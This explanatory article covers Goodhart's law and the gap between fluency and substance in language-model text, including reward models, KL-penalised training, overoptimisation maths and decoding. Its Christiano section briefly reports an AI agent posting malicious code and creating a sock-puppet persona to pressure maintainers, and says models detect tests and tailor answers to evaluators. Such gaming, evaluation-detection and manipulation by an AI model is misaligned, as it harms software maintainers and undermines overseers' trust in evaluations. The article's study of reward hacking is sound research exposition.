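# Goodhart's law and the gap between fluency and substance in AI-generated text

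## What fluency and substance mean, and how language models are trained and graded

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people turn it into a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy. A common complaint about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is that much of their text is grammatical, well organised and plausible sentence by sentence but tells the reader little or misleads. Goodhart's law is often used to explain this, because developers train these models partly on ratings of their answers, and a rating records how good an answer looked to the grader. How much this explains the complaint is disputed.

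### Two answers to one question

Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps. A polished answer might run:

> Storing cooked rice safely is an important part of any well-run kitchen. Shelf life can vary with a range of factors, from preparation method to storage conditions. By following good food-safety practices and staying alert to signs of spoilage, you can enjoy your leftovers with confidence.

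And a plain one:

> It's safest to eat cooked rice within a day and to refrigerate it within an hour of cooking. Rice carries bacterial spores that survive boiling. If the rice is left out, they grow and make a toxin that you can't smell and that reheating won't destroy.

*Fluency* is how natural, grammatical and easy to read the language is. *Substance* is what a reader gets from a text that is true, relevant and specific enough to use. The plain answer contains a time limit, a reason for it and a warning. The polished answer is very fluent, but it leaves a person with a pan of rice no better off, or slightly worse off, because it advises them to watch for signs of spoilage when the toxin gives no sign. That advice still looks right, because food-safety leaflets are full of similar sentences and it follows smoothly from the sentence before. A text has *local plausibility* when each sentence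 looks right given the ones around it, whether or not the whole is sound.

A *surface feature* is a property of a text that an editor could change without changing the content, such as length, lists, jargon or a confident tone. An editor could put the plain answer under a bold heading, break it into bullets and replace "get it in the fridge" with "ensure prompt refrigeration", and the reader would learn the same things about rice.

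Surface features still have value. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described below, argues that the style of a piece of information is crucial to how people learn from it. One of the book's examples, a comparison of two answers about sleeping better, also shows why style is hard to study. The short answer, typical of an early language model, is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine, and a quiet, dark room. The long one has headings, numbered steps and bullets, and it also has advice that the short one lacks, such as getting five to ten minutes of morning light and seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Because the long answer has both more formatting and more content, a person's preference for it doesn't reveal which of the two they are responding to.

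### From next-word prediction to reinforcement learning

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run it over a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and at every point the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(next token | the tokens before it).

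The result is a *base model*, which does little more than continue text. Lambert gives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. The continuation correctly begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and finally calendar facts about 2009. Each fragment resembles something on a web page, but together they make a muddled answer. Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages of training, replies in two sentences that Bush was president and served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009.

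The standard recipe for getting from the one behaviour to the other dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. Developers begin by training the base model on carefully chosen questions with good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the model now picks up the habit of answering. Then they collect comparisons: a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To these choices the developers fit a *reward model*, usually a further-trained copy of the language model whose output is a single number, the score r. The usual form of the fit, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set it out, is the Bradley–Terry model:

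P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made.

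Only differences in score matter here. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no particular value of r marks an answer as correct. The formula also doesn't include the reason for a choice. If raters see many pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in length, and they pick the longer one 73% of the time, the best fit scores the longer answer one point higher.

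Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the language model through reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard set-up, one score covers the whole answer, so a high score for a useful answer also reinforces any empty paragraph in it.

Developers don't let this run freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

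expected score − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. In words: an answer that the starting model would almost never have written is expensive, and training favours it only if its score covers the cost. A large β holds the model close to where it began; a small β leaves it freer to chase the score. The reason for the leash is that a reward model is only as good as the comparisons behind it. Strong optimisation, as Wang and colleagues describe it, pushes the model toward kinds of text that were rare in those comparisons, and there superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score. But the penalty measures distance from the starting model and nothing else. A vague, smooth answer that the starting model would readily have produced costs next to nothing.

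For mathematics and code, developers can skip the reward model and have a program check whether the final answer matches the known answer or the tests pass. Lambert's team named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in its autumn 2024 work on Tülu 3, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it famous. R1's reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for training its base model. Lambert reports that the compute used for these later stages of training has grown dramatically since.

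Automatic checks are hard to sway with fluent prose, but they are narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that if only the final answer counts, a lucky guess with invented working earns the same reward as a real derivation. Most writing also has no final answer to check. A *hard-to-check task* is one, such as writing a strategy memo or a literature review, where neither a program nor a quick expert reading can tell good work from bad. For these tasks, developers rely on people's opinions or on a *model judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare texts. A model judge is cheaper than a person, but the flaws it tends to miss and the styles it tends to favor affect the reward.

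### What a score stands for

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard to measure. The pipeline above uses two. Nobody observes the true quality of an answer, q, directly, so a person's rating, h, given under time pressure, serves as a proxy for it. A reward model learns to imitate such ratings, and its score, s, serves as a proxy for h. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to increase s.

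Wang and colleagues work with a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward. It helps to split it:

q − s = (q − h) + (h − s)

The last term, h − s, is imitation error. More comparisons and a better reward model should shrink it. The term q − h is the rater's own error, and more comparisons of the same kind won't touch it, since they only let the reward model copy the error more faithfully. (The subtraction is loose, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. What counts is whether the proxy puts answers in the right order, which is also how Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward.)

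In the rice example, a rater with two minutes and no knowledge of microbiology might well pick the polished answer, which sounds responsible and complete. A reward model that predicted this rater's choices perfectly would also score the polished answer higher. With half an hour and a food-safety manual, the rater would probably prefer the other answer. On a hard-to-check task, half an hour might not be enough, so the distinction between rating and quality matters most there.

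### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks adopted money supply targets to control inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. British authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and the British economist Charles Goodhart called the experience of running it troublesome in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). The paper dates back to a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies it as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In the original wording, any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control.

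Goodhart later explained what had prompted the line. By 1975, many of the relationships between money and income had broken down. Oil prices and unstable interest rates would have disturbed them anyway, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that banks had picked as targets. Goodhart also described the remark as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and expressed surprise that anyone came to use it seriously.

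The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had already extended the law from money to accountability in general. The paper gives the example of examinations, where the more everyone expects a certain performance, the less the results distinguish one student from another.

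Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's but vaguer, because it leaves open how the measure goes bad. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, much as a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit. In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises the grades themselves. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. The stock example is the story, possibly apocryphal, that a British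 bounty on cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

Only the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law requires someone to game the measure. Training on ratings could therefore make text emptier even if neither the model nor its trainers intend to deceive anyone.

The law has a serious limit. It predicts that optimising a proxy can make it less reliable, but not when that will happen. Wang and colleagues note that early in training, a high proxy score does go along with genuine quality, which is presumably why developers keep using reward models. *Overoptimisation* means pushing a proxy score so far that the real goal stops improving or gets worse. Finding out whether a particular model has reached that point requires measurement.

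### Slop, and four explanations for it

People call the result *slop*, meaning generic, low-value text that seems to come from an AI. Scientific American dates references to "AI slop" to 2022 at the latest. In *Word: Slop*, a note to a mailing list for word researchers, O'Toole (2024) found "AI-generated slop" in a *Rolling Stone* article of January 2024. The term became popular that May. A poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" predicted that "slop" would become the word for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email, and a day later the programmer Simon Willison spread the idea on a widely read blog. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society made it their word of the year for 2025.

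People use the word "slop" for somewhat different faults. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, uses it for material that someone generates mindlessly and thrusts on people who never asked for it, a definition that concerns manners as much as quality. Willison's example was a Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. By this definition, a hollow answer to a question you asked a model isn't slop. Kommers and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, think that no strict definition will work, and list features that most examples share: superficial competence with little substance, far less effort than the result would once have taken, and suitability for mass production. The first feature is the gap between fluency and substance. The academic accounts that *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) reviews, including a taxonomy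 for judging text, likewise define slop mainly by low informational utility, questionable quality and formulaic style.

The complaint is about inaccuracy as well as emptiness. The Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* describes slop as vague, buzzword-filled text with no real point. It also discusses what the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter and two co-authors call "careless speech", which is subtle inaccuracies and oversimplifications in a confident tone. Wachter argues that such errors are harder to catch than lies because they have no agenda behind them, so a suspicious reader has no pattern to look for. The line about signs of spoilage is an error of this sort.

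There are four main explanations for why language models produce fluent text that lacks substance, and more than one may be true. The first is that training for approval rewards whatever looks good to a grader, so models produce more of it. The second is that next-word prediction, an earlier stage of training, favours typical text over the particular thing a reader needs. The third is that readers learned to take polish as a sign of knowledge and effort when it was hard to produce, and they still take it that way. The fourth and simplest is that models often can't supply the substance, in which case more capable models should close the gap.

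## The view that training for approval rewards whatever looks good

A grader sees the text of an answer, but whether the answer is true and helps the person who asked depends on facts outside the text. The grader can check a few of these facts and has to guess the rest. If a right answer and a wrong one look equally good, they get the same grade and training strengthens both, and if the wrong one looks slightly better, training favours it. On this view, training on approval should be expected to produce empty or misleading text, because the grade alone determines what training strengthens. The AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Ryan Greenblatt hold versions of this view.

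Wang and colleagues argue that a score compresses the many things people want from an answer into a single number, so very different answers get the same score. The traits that still affect the score are the ones that are easy to see, such as length and tidy formatting. The researchers argue that training gradually shifts a model toward these traits because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

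The view depends largely on the claim that polish is easier to learn than substance, which is plausible for two reasons. First, polish transfers across topics. An update that makes a model more likely to open with a reassuring sentence can raise its scores on questions about both rice and tax law, whereas learning about bacterial spores helps with only a few questions about food. Second, reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes writes, and polish is nearly always within its reach. The model can put headings in almost any draft, but if none of its drafts mentions the spores, grading can't teach it to mention them.

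### Choosing the best of 100 drafts

None of this shows that substance suffers, since a grader who likes both polish and substance might get more of both. A small model shows when substance does suffer and when it doesn't.

Suppose a language model writes 100 drafts of an answer and a grader keeps the one with the highest grade. Each draft has some amount of substance, S, and some amount of surface appeal, F. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so the average draft scores zero on each, and one unit is one standard deviation. The grade is

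grade = S + kF

where k is the weight the grader gives to surface appeal. With k = 2, one unit of polish counts for as much as two units of substance. Few graders would choose that weight deliberately, but someone who sees polish at a glance and has to guess at substance could end up with it.

Write ρ for the correlation between S and F across the drafts. The variance of the grade is then 1 + k² + 2kρ, and the covariance of S with the grade is 1 + kρ. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Putting these together gives what the grader can expect from the winning draft:

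expected S = 2.51 × (1 + kρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ)

expected F = 2.51 × (k + ρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ)

| Weight on surface appeal (k) | Correlation (ρ) | Winner's substance | Winner's surface appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | +1.12 | +2.24 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | +2.17 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.31 | +2.18 |
| 1 | −0.6 | +1.12 | +1.12 |

If substance and polish are independent, even a grader biased toward polish helps the reader. The winning draft has 1.12 standard deviations more substance than a typical one, although four fifths of its lead in the grade comes from polish. A grader who looked only at substance would pick a draft with 2.51 standard deviations more substance than a typical one.

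If the two compete, with a correlation of −0.6, the winner is about as polished as before and has *less* substance than a draft picked at random. The denominator in the formula is always positive here, so the sign depends only on 1 + kρ. Substance falls exactly when

ρ < −1/k

For k = 2 the threshold is −0.5. A correlation can't go below −1, so if a grader gives polish no more weight than substance, their choices never lower substance, however negative the correlation between the two. In the last row of the table, halving k changes a loss of 0.31 into a gain of 1.12.

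The condition doesn't depend on the number of drafts. Grading 1,000 drafts instead of 100 raises the 2.51 to 3.24, which makes a gain larger or a loss worse but never turns one into the other. To produce a case where some optimisation helps and more of it hurts, the model would need a different kind of error.

In this model, a draft's grade is the sum of its polish and its substance. Among drafts with the same grade, more polish therefore always means less substance, even if the two are independent across all drafts. Readers mostly see text that has already been selected in a similar way, so they may well notice that the most polished pieces have the least substance and blame the grading, even though the grading here improved what they read.

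### Why polish and substance might compete

Across writers, fluency and substance are probably positively correlated, since people who know a subject tend to write about it more clearly. But the grader in the model compares drafts of one answer by one writer. Because the writer's ability is the same for every draft, the drafts differ only in how they trade fluency against substance.

Length is the most obvious limit. If people expect an answer of 60 words, a sentence about the importance of food safety takes the place of one about spores. Effort is limited too. A human writer has an afternoon, and a model has a limited number of tokens to reason with before it answers. Using that time or those tokens to smooth the prose leaves less for finding out how long rice keeps.

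Specific claims also risk being marked wrong. A grader who has always heard two hours may mark down "Refrigerate it within an hour" even if the claim is sound, but nobody can mark down "shelf life can vary with a range of factors". A specific claim earns credit from a grader who knows it's right, loses credit with one who believes it's wrong, and earns little from one who has no idea. If most graders have no idea and a few are mistaken, the vague sentence is safer. Unlike the limits on length and effort, this pressure comes from the grading itself, and better grading can reverse it. When graders have a reliable reference answer, specific claims start to score higher than vague ones.

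These reasons make a negative correlation plausible, but we can't estimate its size from them. The −0.6 above and k = 2 are both illustrative values.

### A rare bad answer that wins

Training a model differs from choosing among finished drafts, but the mathematics is similar. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the best possible result of training with the KL penalty, whose weight is β. The optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If S and F are normal, this changes average substance by (1 + kρ)/β. Average substance therefore falls under the same condition as before, ρ < −1/k, and a smaller β only makes the change larger.

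Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, then gives an example that behaves differently. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each has an *acceptability*, the probability that it is a good answer, and a *spurious score* for a feature that raters reward although it has no bearing on acceptability. The reward model's score is 0.6 × acceptability + 0.4 × spurious score.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward model's score |
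|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Answer C might imitate an official leaflet and cite invented references. It is the worst of the three answers but has the highest score, by 0.02.

A developer who checked this reward model against the starting model's output would find little wrong, because A and B make up 98% of the answers and the score ranks them correctly. Score and acceptability are also positively correlated across all three. But as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to C, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 in the starting model to 0.4.

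Gans gives those two endpoints. Applying the same formula to values of β in between shows the route from one to the other:

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
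| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training replaces B with A, as the developer wanted. Once B is gone, only replacing A with C can raise the score further. Below a β of about 0.008, the model is worse than it was before training. The average score rises in every row, so a developer who tracked only the score would see steady progress. Experiments with real reward models have produced curves of this shape.

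Picking the best of several drafts has the same problem. With 10 drafts from the starting model, there is an 18% chance that at least one is answer C, and the selected draft's average acceptability is 0.81. With 100 drafts, the chance rises to 87% and average acceptability drops to 0.47. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that how readily this kind of selection finds a rare flaw depends on how often the flaw occurs and how many drafts there are.

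Gans made up the numbers, so they don't show that real reward models have an answer C. But the example does show that a positive correlation between score and quality, measured before training, doesn't guarantee what happens afterward. When developers must train on a score that may be wrong, Gans advises keeping β large.

### The four kinds of Goodhart failure in text

Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple formal model of each of their four kinds of Goodhart failure and note that the kinds often occur together. Each kind also has a counterpart in writing.

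*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose an editor publishes the best-reviewed of 100 essays. The essay is probably good, and it probably also had a generous reviewer. The independent case in the selection model is of this type, with surface appeal as the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it, but the winners are still better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. It calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to discount a high score. The discount gives the editor a more realistic opinion of the winning essay, but it won't change which essay wins unless the editor has separate information about the reviewers.

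Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of *extremal* failure, where optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. In one, the measure was a simplification good enough for ordinary cases. Among answers of 50 to 300 words, longer ones may well tell the reader more, and a reward model that learns "longer is better" from them will be roughly right. In a 2,000-word answer, the extra length is padding. In the other version, the relationship itself changes past some point. A fairly confident tone often goes with knowledge, but an answer that never hedges probably comes from a writer who isn't keeping track of what they know. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as the more frightening kind, since behaviour can change sharply and with little warning. Answer C is close to this, because it was too rare at the start to disturb the correlation.

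In *causal* failure, someone changes the measure without changing the goal. A human writer who cites sources has usually read some of them, and the reading improves the argument. Training a model to add citations produces the citations without the reading. This can happen even if the grader understands perfectly how the measure and the goal were originally related. In a working system described by Wahi, an automatic search for better prompts raised the pass rate that a model judge gave to the system's rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, stayed the same.

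*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own aims. If a company screens job applications with a model judge, and applicants learn that the judge gives higher scores to a certain structure, they'll use that structure whether or not they can do the job. By deliberately writing for the judge, they make its scores less useful to the company.

### Christiano's warning

An AI model could also be the second party. Paul Christiano gave a similar warning in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, now heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened the first lecture by claiming a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years.

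Field (2026) reports in *Sock puppets* that Christiano and the lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argued that training on ratings gives a model an incentive to get a high score and doesn't teach it to genuinely help people. Field adds that models are learning to game the grading as they become more complex. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's point that models can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they predict the evaluator wants.

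This is a strong form of the approval view, from someone who helped to build the method, but it isn't evidence for the view. The main case in Field's report is a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a British government evaluation and then created a second persona to pressure the software's maintainers. That is alarming, but it does little to explain why an answer on storing rice would be vague. Cheating may also be declining. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in which Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, though not to be enough for controlling a superintelligence.

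Training for approval can explain empty text without assuming that the model reasons about its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known boat-racing program hacked its reward by running up points without finishing the course, though it had no concept of a reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, if it considers faking a test result, decides that a grader would catch it, and does the work properly. Like the boat-racing program, a model that pads its answers because padding scored well doesn't need to know that a grader exists.

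### When a flawed grade does little harm

Training on approval has worked even though every grade is imperfect, so imperfection alone does not ruin a text. Wahi's simplest example of a harmless error is a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The error can also vary from one question to the next, because only answers to the same question are compared. A grader can therefore be too generous to all medical answers without doing harm, but being too generous to all long answers does harm because the answers being compared differ in length. Gans similarly proves that training on a score equal to acceptability never lowers average acceptability, whatever the value of β.

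When errors do affect the ranking, the damage depends on how often very large ones occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one applies depends on how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as the error gets larger (the tail of the error distribution).

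*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this idea to the training of language models. It treats the score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t; otherwise it is light-tailed, as the normal distribution is. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, raises quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an enormous average score while staying almost identical to the starting model and no better than it.

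An example shows how the second result is possible. Suppose the probability that an error exceeds x points is 1/x³, so that an error above 1,000 points happens once in a billion answers. A model that learns to produce those answers 1% of the time gains at least 10 points on average, and its KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.15. With errors above a million points, it can gain as much by producing them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. The penalty is then tiny, and nearly all of the model's answers are unchanged. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of one point, producing the 1,000-point ones 1% of the time would raise the divergence to about 5,000.

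Kwa and colleagues then checked two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of passages, some made of random tokens and some written by a Llama chat model, and the scores mostly looked normally distributed. They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and the divergence by about 13. So these reward models seem to be light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and the models were small even for 2024, so this is at best mild reassurance about current systems.

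Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause overoptimisation, yet Leo Gao and colleagues had found it in experiments with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails because the answers that a reward model overrates most also tend to be worse. The competition between polish and substance is one example of this.

This can happen even without straightforward competition. In a variant of an example by Kwa and colleagues, suppose graders judge terrible and excellent essays exactly, but misjudge middling ones by a wide margin, too high as often as too low. Their average error is zero at every level of quality, and their errors are light-tailed. Under strong selection, the top grades still go to overrated middling essays, because large errors in grading middling essays are more common than outstanding essays. However many essays the graders read, the winners'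 quality stays in the middling range.

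## The view that next-word prediction produces typical text

A model could write empty text even if nobody had ever graded its answers. It first learns to predict the next word across much of the web, where much of the writing on any subject is generic. On this view, a vague answer about storing rice is a fair imitation of the average page on the topic. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on why models overuse the "not X but Y" construction, notes that a substantial fraction of web text is advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages, where emphatic contrasts are associated with engagement. The essay treats this as a plausible but unmeasured pressure.

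### What the loss counts

Training minimises the average of −ln p(next word | the words before it), called the *cross-entropy loss*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the example "I really like chocolate", where the loss on "chocolate" depends on the probability the model gave it after the first three words. A word that the model gave a 98% chance has a loss of 0.02 *nats*, the unit of this loss, and one that it gave a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3 nats.

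This average weights every word equally. In a 200-word passage about rice, for example, 195 words might be routine and five ("day", "hour", "spores", "toxin" and "reheating") might carry the facts. A second model might predict each routine word better than the first model by 0.05 nats, and each factual word worse by 1.5 nats.

- Saved on routine words: 195 × 0.05 = 9.75 nats
- Lost on factual words: 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 nats

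The second model's loss is lower by 2.25 nats over the passage. But an improvement of 0.05 nats only raises a probability of 60% to 63%, while a decline of 1.5 nats cuts a probability of 45% to 10%. If the first model gave each of the five factual words a 45% chance, it had about a 2% chance of getting all five right. The second model's chance is about 1,800 times smaller.

In next-word prediction, a model also tends to learn generic wording before specific facts, because the wording transfers across topics, as it does in training on ratings. Far more pages contain "good food-safety practices" than mention that spores survive boiling, so a model learns the phrase first.

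### Why lower loss should still bring substance

The second model in the example had to give up facts to gain fluency. A model with enough capacity for both can lower its loss by learning both, and eventually the routine words offer little further improvement. If a model already gives each routine word a 98% chance and each factual word 10%, the 195 routine words contribute 3.9 nats to the total loss and the five factual words contribute 11.5. Even perfect prediction of the routine words would save only 3.9 nats, so most of the remaining improvement has to come from the facts. The training gradient on the correct word's raw score is also proportional to 1 − p, which makes it 45 times larger for a factual word here than for a routine one.

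This is a good reply, but it is weaker for real prose, where routine words are rarely 98% predictable. A writer can "keep" rice or "store" it, and knowing about food doesn't help predict which. Some of the loss is therefore impossible for any model to eliminate, and we can't tell from the average how much of the rest concerns facts.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, makes a strong case for the loss as a measure of progress. He argues that the various methods of building AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. The post also disclosed OpenAI's own losses. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.91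 to 0.76 reduces the total loss over 200 tokens by 30 nats, far more than anything in the rice example.

Most of that fall is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. People disagree about why. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the most likely reason is that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then caught up.

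Models can improve without a lower loss, so substance doesn't depend on loss alone. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, so OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that in open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier.

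Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss measures the raw model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect such gains. Base models therefore seem to have a lot of knowledge and skill that their default text doesn't show. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so the recent fall in loss is only indirect evidence about prose.

### Picking words from the probabilities

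A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a separate *decoding* rule uses these probabilities to choose one. If a model predicted perfectly and the rule drew each word at random according to its probability, the output would on average be as specific as human writing. A rule that favours the most probable words makes the output less specific.

Suppose that among pages giving a time limit for rice, six different limits each have a 12% share and the phrase "a limited time" has 28%. Although nearly three quarters of the pages give a number, the vague phrase is the most probable continuation because the specific answers are divided among six limits. A decoding rule that always chose the most probable continuation would produce a vague answer from mostly specific sources.

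The most probable passage can also be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, though you would not expect to see it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman and colleagues made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, search for highly probable continuations. It wrote bland prose and often got stuck repeating a phrase. Human writing was less probable and much more uneven, with predictable words next to surprising ones. When GPT-2 instead picked each word at random according to its probability, the text became incoherent, because the many unlikely words together made up a sizeable share of the probability. The researchers proposed *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, such as 0.9.

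Another common setting is the *temperature*, T. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With two possible words at 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.5 makes the split 69% to 31%, and a temperature of one sixth makes it 92% to 8%. Today's chatbots seldom get stuck in loops as GPT-2 did, but a low temperature still favours the most probable phrase.

### Guessing on right-or-wrong tests

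Prediction can also produce specific claims that are false. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model sees thousands of sentences that give someone's birthday and learns their form, so its false dates look like real ones. But it may see a given person's birthday only once. They argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

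Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the popular tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, while an admission earns zero, so even a one-in-365 guess raises the expected score. Developers who train models to do well on such tests, or choose between models by their results, therefore favour guessing.

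Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess becomes

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 50% sure expects to lose one point by guessing.

Tests of this kind discourage vague answers, which a rater who can't check the facts may accept. For example, a test that asks for a number of hours gives "shelf life can vary" a zero. Right-or-wrong grading can therefore explain why models confidently invent facts, but not why they write vaguely.

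### Raters who prefer the familiar

*Typicality bias*, people's tendency to prefer text that seems familiar, connects the prediction view with the approval view. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested for this bias with 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to judge an answer more helpful than its counterpart when a base model assigned it a higher probability.

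If q is an answer's quality and p₀ its probability under the starting model, such a rater's score is roughly

score = q + α ln p₀

where α is the strength of the bias. Training with a KL penalty of weight β ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), as in Gans's example. Putting in the biased score gives

new probability ∝ p₀^(1 + α/β) × exp(q/β)

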